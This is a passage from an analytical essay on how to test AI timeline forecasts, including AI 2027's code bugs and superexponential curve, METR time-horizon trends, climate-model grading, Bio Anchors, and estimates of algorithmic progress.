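The central estimates of 4.5 months for $T_0$ and 0.1 for $\alpha$ make the exponent about −6.6. The term in brackets shrinks to zero after $T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months, which makes the horizon infinite. After that, the equation gives meaningless answers.

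| Months after the start | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million working years |

After one year the two curves differ by only about 20%, which is too little to detect with METR's measurements. The difference becomes very large only shortly before the forecast date.

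The curve also makes the required horizon matter less. Lifland's requirement of 10 years is 80 times Jurkovic's. With exponential growth, the horizon would take 28 months to grow from Jurkovic's requirement to Lifland's, but on the superexponential curve it takes less than eight months. The value of $\alpha$ matters much more. The horizon becomes infinite after 56 months if $\alpha$ is 0.08, and after 30 months if it is 0.15. The original model used a fixed value of 0.1, but Lifland added a range in an update soon afterwards.

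#### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival of the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. An AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would be useless, so this looks like a serious fault.

Lifland replied that the test lowered the starting horizon but should also have lengthened the first doubling time, because the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. With that change, the curve would take about 160 years to climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the model breaks at tiny horizons and suggested that the superexponential effect should begin only once horizons reach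 several minutes. He saw little harm in a fault that appears only far from the real starting point.

The reply is reasonable, but it adds an assumption that the code did not contain. Anyone who updates the model with a new horizon has to remember to change the doubling time too.

### A backcast that exposed a bug

The model has a second source of acceleration, which applies even to its "exponential" version: AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's median estimates were a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. If $x$ is the fraction of the required progress made so far, the code calculated the speed-up in between as

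$$1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^x$$

Titotal ran the simulation backwards, which its makers had not done. Averaged with a constant factor for compute, the simulated speed-up in 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

Lifland traced the problem to a bug. He had meant to apply the formula to the gain above 1:

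$$1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^x$$

| Fraction of the required progress | Speed-up in the published code | Speed-up Lifland intended |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (before the start) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 (the start) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 1 (superhuman coder) | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The backcast revealed the mistake because the published formula goes below 1 in the past. Checking the inputs would not have revealed it, since both formulas give the right values at the start and the end. The published formula also made research much too fast in the middle of the forecast. Fixing it moved the median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later.

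The bug had also distorted the backcast of time horizons. With the published code, the superexponential version fit METR's past measurements badly and the exponential version seemed to fit tolerably. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version fits much better and the exponential version fits the early systems worse. A calculation that leaves out AI's help with research gives a similar result. Traced back from 15 minutes in April 2025, the superexponential curve reaches two seconds, GPT-3's 80% horizon, in July 2019, less than a year before GPT-3's release. The exponential curve, which doubles every 4.5 months, reaches two seconds around the end of 2021, a year and a half after the release.

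Lifland admits that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. The lack of testing makes the fit somewhat better evidence than one produced by tuning. But the forecasters had seen METR's chart when they chose their numbers, and the oldest data points come from very short tasks that differ from the rest.

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for criticism, and gave titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting the mistakes they found, and a few smaller ones, moved the simpler method's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's numbers. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and his co-authors call revisions of this size normal in a young field, but correcting these mistakes had added more than two years to the forecast, almost as long as the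 whole wait it had originally predicted.

### Results the model did not use or produce

The AI 2027 website explained its forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027 with a chart of past time horizons and a curve running through them into the future. Titotal could not find this curve in the code. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The chart also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

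Lifland confirmed that he had drawn the curve separately, to give a rough idea of the forecast. When he compared it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, the curve was at the edge of their range and rose too fast in 2025. He later found that the chart's code had its own bug, which applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon.

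This mattered because members of the project had posted the chart with new results added and described the results as consistent with their prediction, though one said it was far too early to tell. Lifland and his co-authors argue that the mistake made their case look weaker. The model's real central path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked like stronger evidence of fast progress. That may be true, but results above the path would also have been an error in the model's forecast. Readers who saw the new results match the curve could not have known that the model hadn't produced it.

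The second method, which the forecasters preferred, had a similar problem. It began by estimating when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, a score they considered equal to the best human's. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation used a range typed in by each forecaster, not the fit. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

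Titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologized after finding that a table in the write-up did list the ranges. The AI Futures Project said that the fit had informed the forecasters' judgment, clarified the text, and agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point. The forecasters could not have learned much from the fit anyway, because they had assumed its most important number, a maximum score of 2. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the curve levelled off almost immediately. With any assumed maximum below 1.5, the curve would never have reached the target.

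### Is faster-than-exponential growth plausible?

Past data could not settle whether the horizon would grow superexponentially, so both sides also argued from what long tasks are like.

Lifland's main argument starts from an AI that is better than people at every coding task, however long. Because the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, this AI would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Titotal finds an infinite horizon absurd, since people could do a great deal with unlimited time. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If the horizon measured the number of steps in a task, there would always be tasks too hard for any AI.

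The argument also provides little information about timing. Growth could stay exponential for years and speed up only near the end, though Lifland considers such a sudden change unlikely.

A second argument is that long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do this for a year-long task has most of the skills it needs for a two-year one. The forecasters guessed that going from week-long to year-long tasks would be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings of task length, and $0.9^6$ is 0.53, so the guess matches the 10% rule. Titotal doubts it, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects.

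Titotal was clearly right on one point. The forecasters had cited AI companies' shorter delays between training and release as evidence of superexponential growth, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. The AI Futures Project withdrew the argument, but still believes that growth is likely to be superexponential and says it should have given this a probability above 45%. Lifland also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without first working out what his answers implied, and they suggested that the 10% rule speeds up too early, at short horizons. He kept the same type of curve for the project's next model because he found no better one that was equally simple.

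### Six curves for the same data

Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well despite giving very different forecasts. The superexponential curve became infinite before 2030, while the other accelerated more gently and gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which points to trust, and noted when they would reach the two forecasters' required horizons:

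| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

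These dates came from data available in mid-2025, so later measurements can test them. According to Todd, the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. The first two curves required a horizon of 1.5 working months, about 250 hours, by mid-2026. Measurement error cannot explain a gap that large. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

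METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, was too slow. The horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to three hours in April 2026, which means it doubled about every four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a similar doubling time of 129 days for all systems since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158. The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves, since none of ErnestScribbler's variations changed it by as much as 10%.

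So at least three of the six curves have failed as forecasts. Of the other three, one reaches Jurkovic's requirement in mid-2027, one reaches it in mid-2029, and one never does. The failure of the AI 2027 curve is evidence against Jurkovic's median inputs and the published code, but not against the whole model, because it gave substantial probability to later dates.

The measurements may not distinguish between the remaining curves soon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration early in the year could have been noise. The time-horizon scale can also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder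 for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. If AI improved steadily, its measured horizon would therefore rise quickly through this range and then appear to slow down, and someone fitting a curve to those years could mistake a feature of the tasks for a change in the pace of AI progress.

Longer horizons on METR's tasks may also be weak evidence of progress on other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. If so, a curve could predict METR's measurements well and still give too early a date for the superhuman coder.

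### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. It fits an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had fitted the same type of curve and put the inflection point far in the future. METR explains that such estimates can disagree because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

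Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation in their second model, which treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. Each new technique takes over as the last one levels off, so overall progress can look exponential until the techniques run out. The fitted curve for basic models began to slow in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was projected to begin slowing in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, progress would then flatten.

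Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the simple S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this in-sample comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to minimize squared error in the horizons themselves, which is also the measure used in the comparison, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared error in the horizons depends almost entirely on the newest systems. A 10% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon is 14 minutes, while a 100% error on GPT-2's horizon is two seconds.

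The data they left out provide a better test. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice the height of its inflection point, which here is June 2025. The horizons on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so the curve's ceiling is roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last system in their data, and its horizon on the same set of tasks was 289 minutes, almost five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by May the best systems had reached around 16 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the change raised the horizons of recent systems by about half at most.

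The two-part model did better because it stayed close to METR's long-run line until July 2026. But that line gives only about eight or nine hours for July, so both forecasts were too low.

A later plateau is still possible, and METR's old tasks could not have revealed one above 16 hours. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though AI did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

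Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that 15 data points could not rule out a plateau. But their own curve failed almost at once, and they could have anticipated this with a holdout test.

### Checks to run

The first check is to reproduce all the published charts from the code and plot any forecasts in them over a sample of the model's actual runs. The second is to change each dataset that the write-up presents as evidence and run the model again. Doubling all the RE-Bench scores in the AI 2027 model would have left the simulated dates unchanged, showing within minutes that the code did not use the scores. Running the model backwards takes just as little effort.

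The next step is to hold out the most recent year of data, refit everything, and score the forecast against a simple trend. Repeating this from several cutoffs helps because a forecast from a single date can do well or badly by chance. Forecasts from neighbouring cutoffs share most of their data, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. Where there are too few dates, an evaluator can hold out tasks instead. Fithian did this to show that the re-estimated horizons predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

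Modelers should vary the form of the curve as well as its parameters, because random sampling varies only the parameters. At a minimum, they should try one curve that slows down, one that keeps a constant pace and one that speeds up, and publish the forecast dates from each. If the choice of curve moves the date more than all the other inputs together, the forecast depends mainly on the modeler's judgment about which curve is right.

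Finally, count the adjustable numbers and compare them with the data points. One standard yardstick, the corrected Akaike information criterion, gives each model the score

$$n \ln(\text{mean squared error}) + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of points, $k$ is the number of fitted values, including one for the size of the noise, and lower is better. With METR's original 11 points, a curve with three adjustable numbers must have a mean squared error 38% lower than a straight line's to earn a better score. A curve with six needs one 98% lower. With nine, the number titotal counted in the full version of the simpler method, the last term divides by zero.

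The forecasters chose most of those nine numbers by judgment rather than fitting them to the data. Lifland argues that leaving a factor out of the model would only move it into someone's intuition, where nobody else can inspect it. That is a good reason to write the factors down, but the yardstick can't detect overfitting in numbers chosen by judgment, because people can adjust them after seeing the result. Modellers can guard against this by recording each input and the reason for it before they run the simulation.

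## Testing whether a model explains progress

A backtest covers only the conditions that occurred during the test period. No government capped the size of training runs between 2019 and 2025, so an official who wants to know what a cap would do needs evidence that the model correctly represents the causes of progress.

### What explanation requires

A model that explains progress has to meet conditions that a fitted line does not:

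- **Its parts correspond to real causes.** Compute in METR's eight-parameter model stands for chips that someone could count, whereas a trend line has only the calendar.
- **Its parameters come from evidence other than the outcome.** Otherwise a match with past progress is only an in-sample fit.
- **Its relations survive a change of policy or conditions.** If more compute raises capability by a certain amount before an export control, it should do so afterwards too, unless the model includes a reason for the change.

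The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why the last condition is hard to meet. Suppose unemployment has usually been low in years when prices rose quickly. A government might conclude that it can create jobs by allowing more inflation. But the pattern may have held only because inflation took people by surprise. If the government raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms will come to expect it and build it into wages, and the extra jobs will disappear. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

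AI companies would adapt to new rules too. If a government announced a cap on training runs a year in advance, companies would have a reason to start their largest runs early. Once the cap began, their researchers would look harder for methods that work well in small runs. A model fitted to years without a cap would miss both responses.

### Grading inputs and structure apart

A model can forecast correctly because its errors cancel, for example if it overstates the number of chips and understates the gains from algorithms by the same factor. Correcting only one of these errors makes the forecast worse, so a test of accuracy alone would rank the corrected model below the original.

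The remedy is to run the model again with the inputs that actually occurred:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{outcome} = (\text{forecast} - \text{rerun}) + (\text{rerun} - \text{outcome})$$

Errors in the inputs cause the difference between the forecast and the rerun, while errors in the model's structure (its equations and parameters) cause the difference between the rerun and the outcome.

Climate scientists needed this method because a forecast of warming depends on future emissions as well as on physics. As the climate blog RealClimate (2019) points out, some old projections assumed far too much carbon dioxide for 2020, so they would have been wrong even with perfect physics. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, graded 17 projections published since 1970 against temperatures up to 2017. They first compared warming over time.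 Then they compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences:

$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\text{warming}}{\text{change in human-caused forcing}}$$

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that a doubling would bring. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 17 passed on warming over time, and 14 passed after the correction for forcing:

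| | Passed on implied response | Failed on implied response |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed on warming over time** | 9 | 1 |
| **Failed on warming over time** | 5 | 2 |

One of the five projections that the correction brought into line with observations was the middle scenario that James Hansen's team published in 1988, made famous by testimony to Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves a structural error of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

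J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which went from pass to fail, had two errors that cancelled each other out. Like several others of that decade, it left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made the modelled climate respond too strongly. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Its skill score was 0.91 on temperature, one of the best in the study, but 0.41 on implied response.

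The rise from 10 passes to 14 may overstate how good the models' physics was, because the average skill score was 0.69 on both tests and the second test was easier to pass. Estimates of past forcing are uncertain, which widens the second test's confidence intervals. The method also fails when inputs change abruptly. Hansen's model passed in two scenarios but failed in a third, in which forcing levelled off after 2000, because temperature responds to forcing with a delay. Evaluators of AI models would face a similar problem if investment suddenly stopped growing, since research already paid for would keep producing results.

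Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on politics and economics. Someone who forecasts the date of an AI milestone does have to predict the inputs, because the date depends on them. An evaluator should therefore report both the overall error, for people who relied on the date, and the structural error, for people who plan to update the inputs and use the model again.

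### Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. In Bio Anchors, Cotra projected when effective compute would grow from there to the level she had derived from biology, with a forecast centred on the 2050s. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer figures from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison in his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He judged both models close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year instead of 200%. Both models also left out a third input to compute, the growing length of training runs.

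The error in physical compute was bigger than this verdict suggests. According to Crox, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original settings. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, physical compute contributed about 1.9, compared with 3.6 in the newer figures. Three inputs that were each too low by a factor of only 1.24 would cause this gap.

The table shows the effect of each correction, assuming that transformative AI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 and that growth is constant:

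| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth from algorithms | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 1.3× | 25 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 15 |
| 1.9× | 3× | 13 |
| 3.6× | 3× | 9.7 |

Counting from 2020, these growth rates move the date from 2045 to late 2029. The error in the rate of algorithmic progress has a larger effect when compute grows slowly. In Davidson's original settings, growth in physical compute fell to about 25% a year after 2029. At that pace, each further order of magnitude takes almost five years if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, and less than two if they improve threefold.

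Part of the error in estimating algorithmic progress came from an adjustment that Cotra made by judgment. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), compared six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The compute needed to match the oldest one had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow benchmark, which researchers can aim at directly. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a rate of 68% would have closed the gap in 13 years. So about two of the five years between 15 and 9.7 came from her adjustment, and the other three came from using a source that did not represent language models.

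#### Crox's rerun

Crox's update is close to the rerun that the method requires, but it changed the model's structure as well as its inputs. Correcting the growth rates moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The structural change was to assume that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the compute required for full automation from $10^{36}$ operations to $2 \times 10^{32}$. Together the two changes moved the date to late 2028. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data.

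Even the correction of the inputs involved some fitting. In Davidson's model, algorithmic progress depends on how fast research inputs grow and on an exponent that measures the returns to research. Crox kept Davidson's exponent of 1.25 and chose the growth in inputs that would give threefold progress:

$$2.4^{1.25} \approx 3$$

Crox worked backwards from the outcome, so the match with observed progress is no evidence for the exponent. Separate measurements of the inputs would provide some. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, which fits Crox's figure. But it also cites growth of 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips. If research inputs grew at that rate, an exponent of 0.92 would fit past progress equally well. The choice of exponent greatly affects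 predictions of how much AI can accelerate its own development.

#### Was the structure right?

Alexander thinks the structure of Bio Anchors held up well. Improvement since 2020 came from building enormous data centres, and effective compute remained a useful measure of it. This was a real test, because many of Cotra's contemporaries doubted these assumptions. But it is less clear that physical compute has driven the latest progress. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had dominated recent gains, which would make algorithmic progress, the input Cotra and Davidson estimated worst, more important.

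The central claim of Bio Anchors is that transformative AI will arrive when effective compute reaches a level derived from biology. This claim is untested, because people whose estimates of that level differ by several orders of magnitude could all have expected the AI systems of 2026.

One of the numbers behind it, Cotra's estimate of how efficient algorithms were in 2020, also looks weak. She put them about 2.5 orders of magnitude below the brain, give or take one, based partly on how artificial devices compare with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. An estimate that changes so little over 20 years can be right only by luck, because algorithms improve 190-fold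 in that time at Cotra's own rate of 30% a year. That is 2.3 orders of magnitude, and at threefold a year the improvement is 9.5 orders of magnitude.

Another reader suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs to keep the final date reasonable. There is no evidence that she would have, but the possibility makes it harder to treat the inputs as independent of the result.

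So the structure has survived some tests, but nobody has confirmed it. The report may still have served its purpose as a tool for informing views about timelines, which is how Holden Karnofsky described it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Because Cotra had written down every input, later readers could find the faulty one and replace it.

### What algorithmic progress consists of

Replacing 30% with 200% fixes these models only if the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. The 200% figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had fallen almost threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress this way, as the improvement that growth in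 compute doesn't explain. The method doesn't identify what caused that improvement.

#### Removing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to look for the causes of this progress. They trained small language models with one modern technique removed at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. The techniques included ways of encoding the order of words, keeping signals within a stable range, and adjusting the model's parameters during training. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

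The techniques also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data and for techniques the experiments had not covered brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers grew with scale. LSTMs are an older type of neural network that processes text one piece at a time. Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, replaced them after 2017. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By contrast, removing four of the techniques developed after 2017 from the Transformer made it less efficient by about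 the same factor at every scale.

A second gain that depended on scale came from correcting a mistake. Developers had followed a rule, published in 2020, that led them to make models too large for the amount of data. The better balance that replaced it, known as Chinchilla scaling, makes little difference in small runs and more in large ones. Extended to the scale of typical notable models in 2023, about $10^{22}$ operations, the gains are:

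| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | No |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that grow with compute account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this gap to better data, innovations they did not include, or errors in their extrapolation.

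#### Progress without new algorithms

If a gain grows with scale, the usual method can find algorithmic progress in years when nobody improves an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example. Suppose that developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025, but keep making their models larger. If the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold in that time, a researcher would measure progress of about 39% a year. (The post puts it at 50%.)

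The measured rate therefore depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend may correctly predict the advantage over LSTMs but learn nothing about how much future systems will improve on today's.

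### The replies of 2026

The study's main weakness is that its experiments were small. The LSTM experiments stayed below $10^{17}$ operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the results by about five orders of magnitude. Ho raised this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), although he found the study's argument plausible and accepted that it cast doubt on his own earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve large LSTMs, which would shrink the gap. When they changed the difference between the two scaling curves by 25% in either direction, scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total.

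Ho also argued that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers filter it more carefully, pay experts to write it and use large models to generate it for smaller ones. In one early case, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so it doesn't show that a company at the frontier could reduce its compute by as much.

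*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies a similar breakdown to nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 but costs about 1/600th as much to train. Its rough guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and better use of the chips for 2.5. It estimates that the core algorithms have improved by about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

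This is also Cotra's figure, but the match does not validate her forecast. Her model needed the total reduction in the compute required to reach a given level of ability, including the part due to better data, so a figure that is accurate for another quantity could still be badly wrong as an input.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match a level of ability that another model has already reached falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) isolates the part of the gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues that does not depend on scale.

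| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6× | Gundlach |
| First stage of training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| All training, including better data | 10× (2× to 50×) | Epoch AI |
| Matching an ability already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | MIRI |

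A single rate for the whole industry may be wrong as well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes improvements in benchmark scores to compute, progress shared by all companies, and methods specific to one company. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to making small models more efficient. A model of how fast one company could advance on its own should therefore not use the industry's rate without adjusting it.

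### What follows for extrapolation

Suppose training runs stop growing for five years. A model in which algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute gives a 243-fold gain in effective compute. If the only improvements that continue are those that do not depend on scale, at 9% a year, the gain is 1.5-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues show the difference with two simple equations for capability $C$, algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$:

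$$C = A \times T \qquad\qquad C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

In the left equation, better algorithms raise capability without limit even if compute is fixed. In the right one, which they offer as an extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once $A$ exceeds $T$, and capability levels off at $T^2$. They think the left equation is wrong for past progress, though most models of AI timelines use something like it.

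They also give a reason not to extrapolate the 9%. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. This is the Lucas critique applied to AI research. Both the 200% and the 9% describe a period when compute was growing, so neither is a safe guide to a period when it isn't. The 200% would probably be too high and the 9% too low.

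The last two years provide a rough test. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Kaplan's figures for the Claude models support this. If progress required ever larger training runs, it should have slowed down, but it sped up. This doesn't directly test Gundlach and colleagues' results, which stop in 2023 and leave out reasoning models, but it is evidence against assuming that the pattern they found still holds.

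It doesn't show that algorithms can improve without more compute of any kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore slow progress much less than a cut in the total supply of chips. A model with only one number for compute can't distinguish between the two policies.

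### When a trend line is enough

Finding the causes of progress takes a lot of work, and a trend line may predict next year's time horizon just as well without them. Shmueli showed that leaving out a real cause can even improve a forecast when data are scarce.

A trend line is enough when the forecast is short, the causes keep moving together as they did in the data, and nobody plans to change one of them. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms add a factor of three, effective compute grows 10.8-fold, however the two are connected. But suppose that a chip shortage cuts the growth of compute to 1.5-fold a year, and compare three models that agreed perfectly before the shortage:

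| Model | Yearly growth in effective compute | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line with no inputs | 10.8× | 1,260× |
| Algorithms improve independently of compute | 4.5× | 91× |
| Algorithmic gains depend entirely on growing compute | 2.1× | 10× |

For the last row, the exponent linking algorithmic gains to compute comes from the period before the shortage: $3.6^{0.86}$ is about 3, and $1.5^{0.86}$ is about 1.4. Even perfect accuracy before the shortage could not have shown which row was right. Experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' can provide evidence in advance, especially if someone repeats them at a larger scale.

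A structural model isn't automatically safer than a trend line. With the wrong link between compute and algorithms, it would be wrong by a factor of about nine here, and people may trust it more because it responds to the shortage. Until experiments settle the link, a modeller can run both versions of the model and publish both results. People who use the trend line can record the range of compute growth over which it was fitted and stop relying on it when growth leaves that range.

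## Testing takeoff models before takeoff is observed

A takeoff model forecasts what will happen once AI does AI research without people. No company has reached that point, so evaluators can't backtest the model on past takeoffs. Takeoff may also happen only once, so even a correct forecast would be a single success, and the result may come too late to be useful.

That leaves indirect tests:

1. **Intermediate predictions.** A model that forecasts superintelligence also implies how much AI should be speeding up research now.
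2. **Separately measured parameters.** Researchers can estimate some of the model's numbers, such as how much extra staff can achieve without extra chips, from data that don't involve takeoff.
3. **Agreement between methods.** If forecasts built in different ways give the same date, a mistake in any one of them is less likely to explain it.
4. **Sensitivity to structure.** If a reasonable change to the equations turns a takeoff of months into one of years, the forecast depends mainly on the choice of equations.

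An intermediate prediction is usually the most informative of these, because it can clearly turn out wrong. One of the AI Futures Model's intermediate predictions turned out wrong in November 2026.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model uses the same equations from start to finish, but what limits progress changes along the way.

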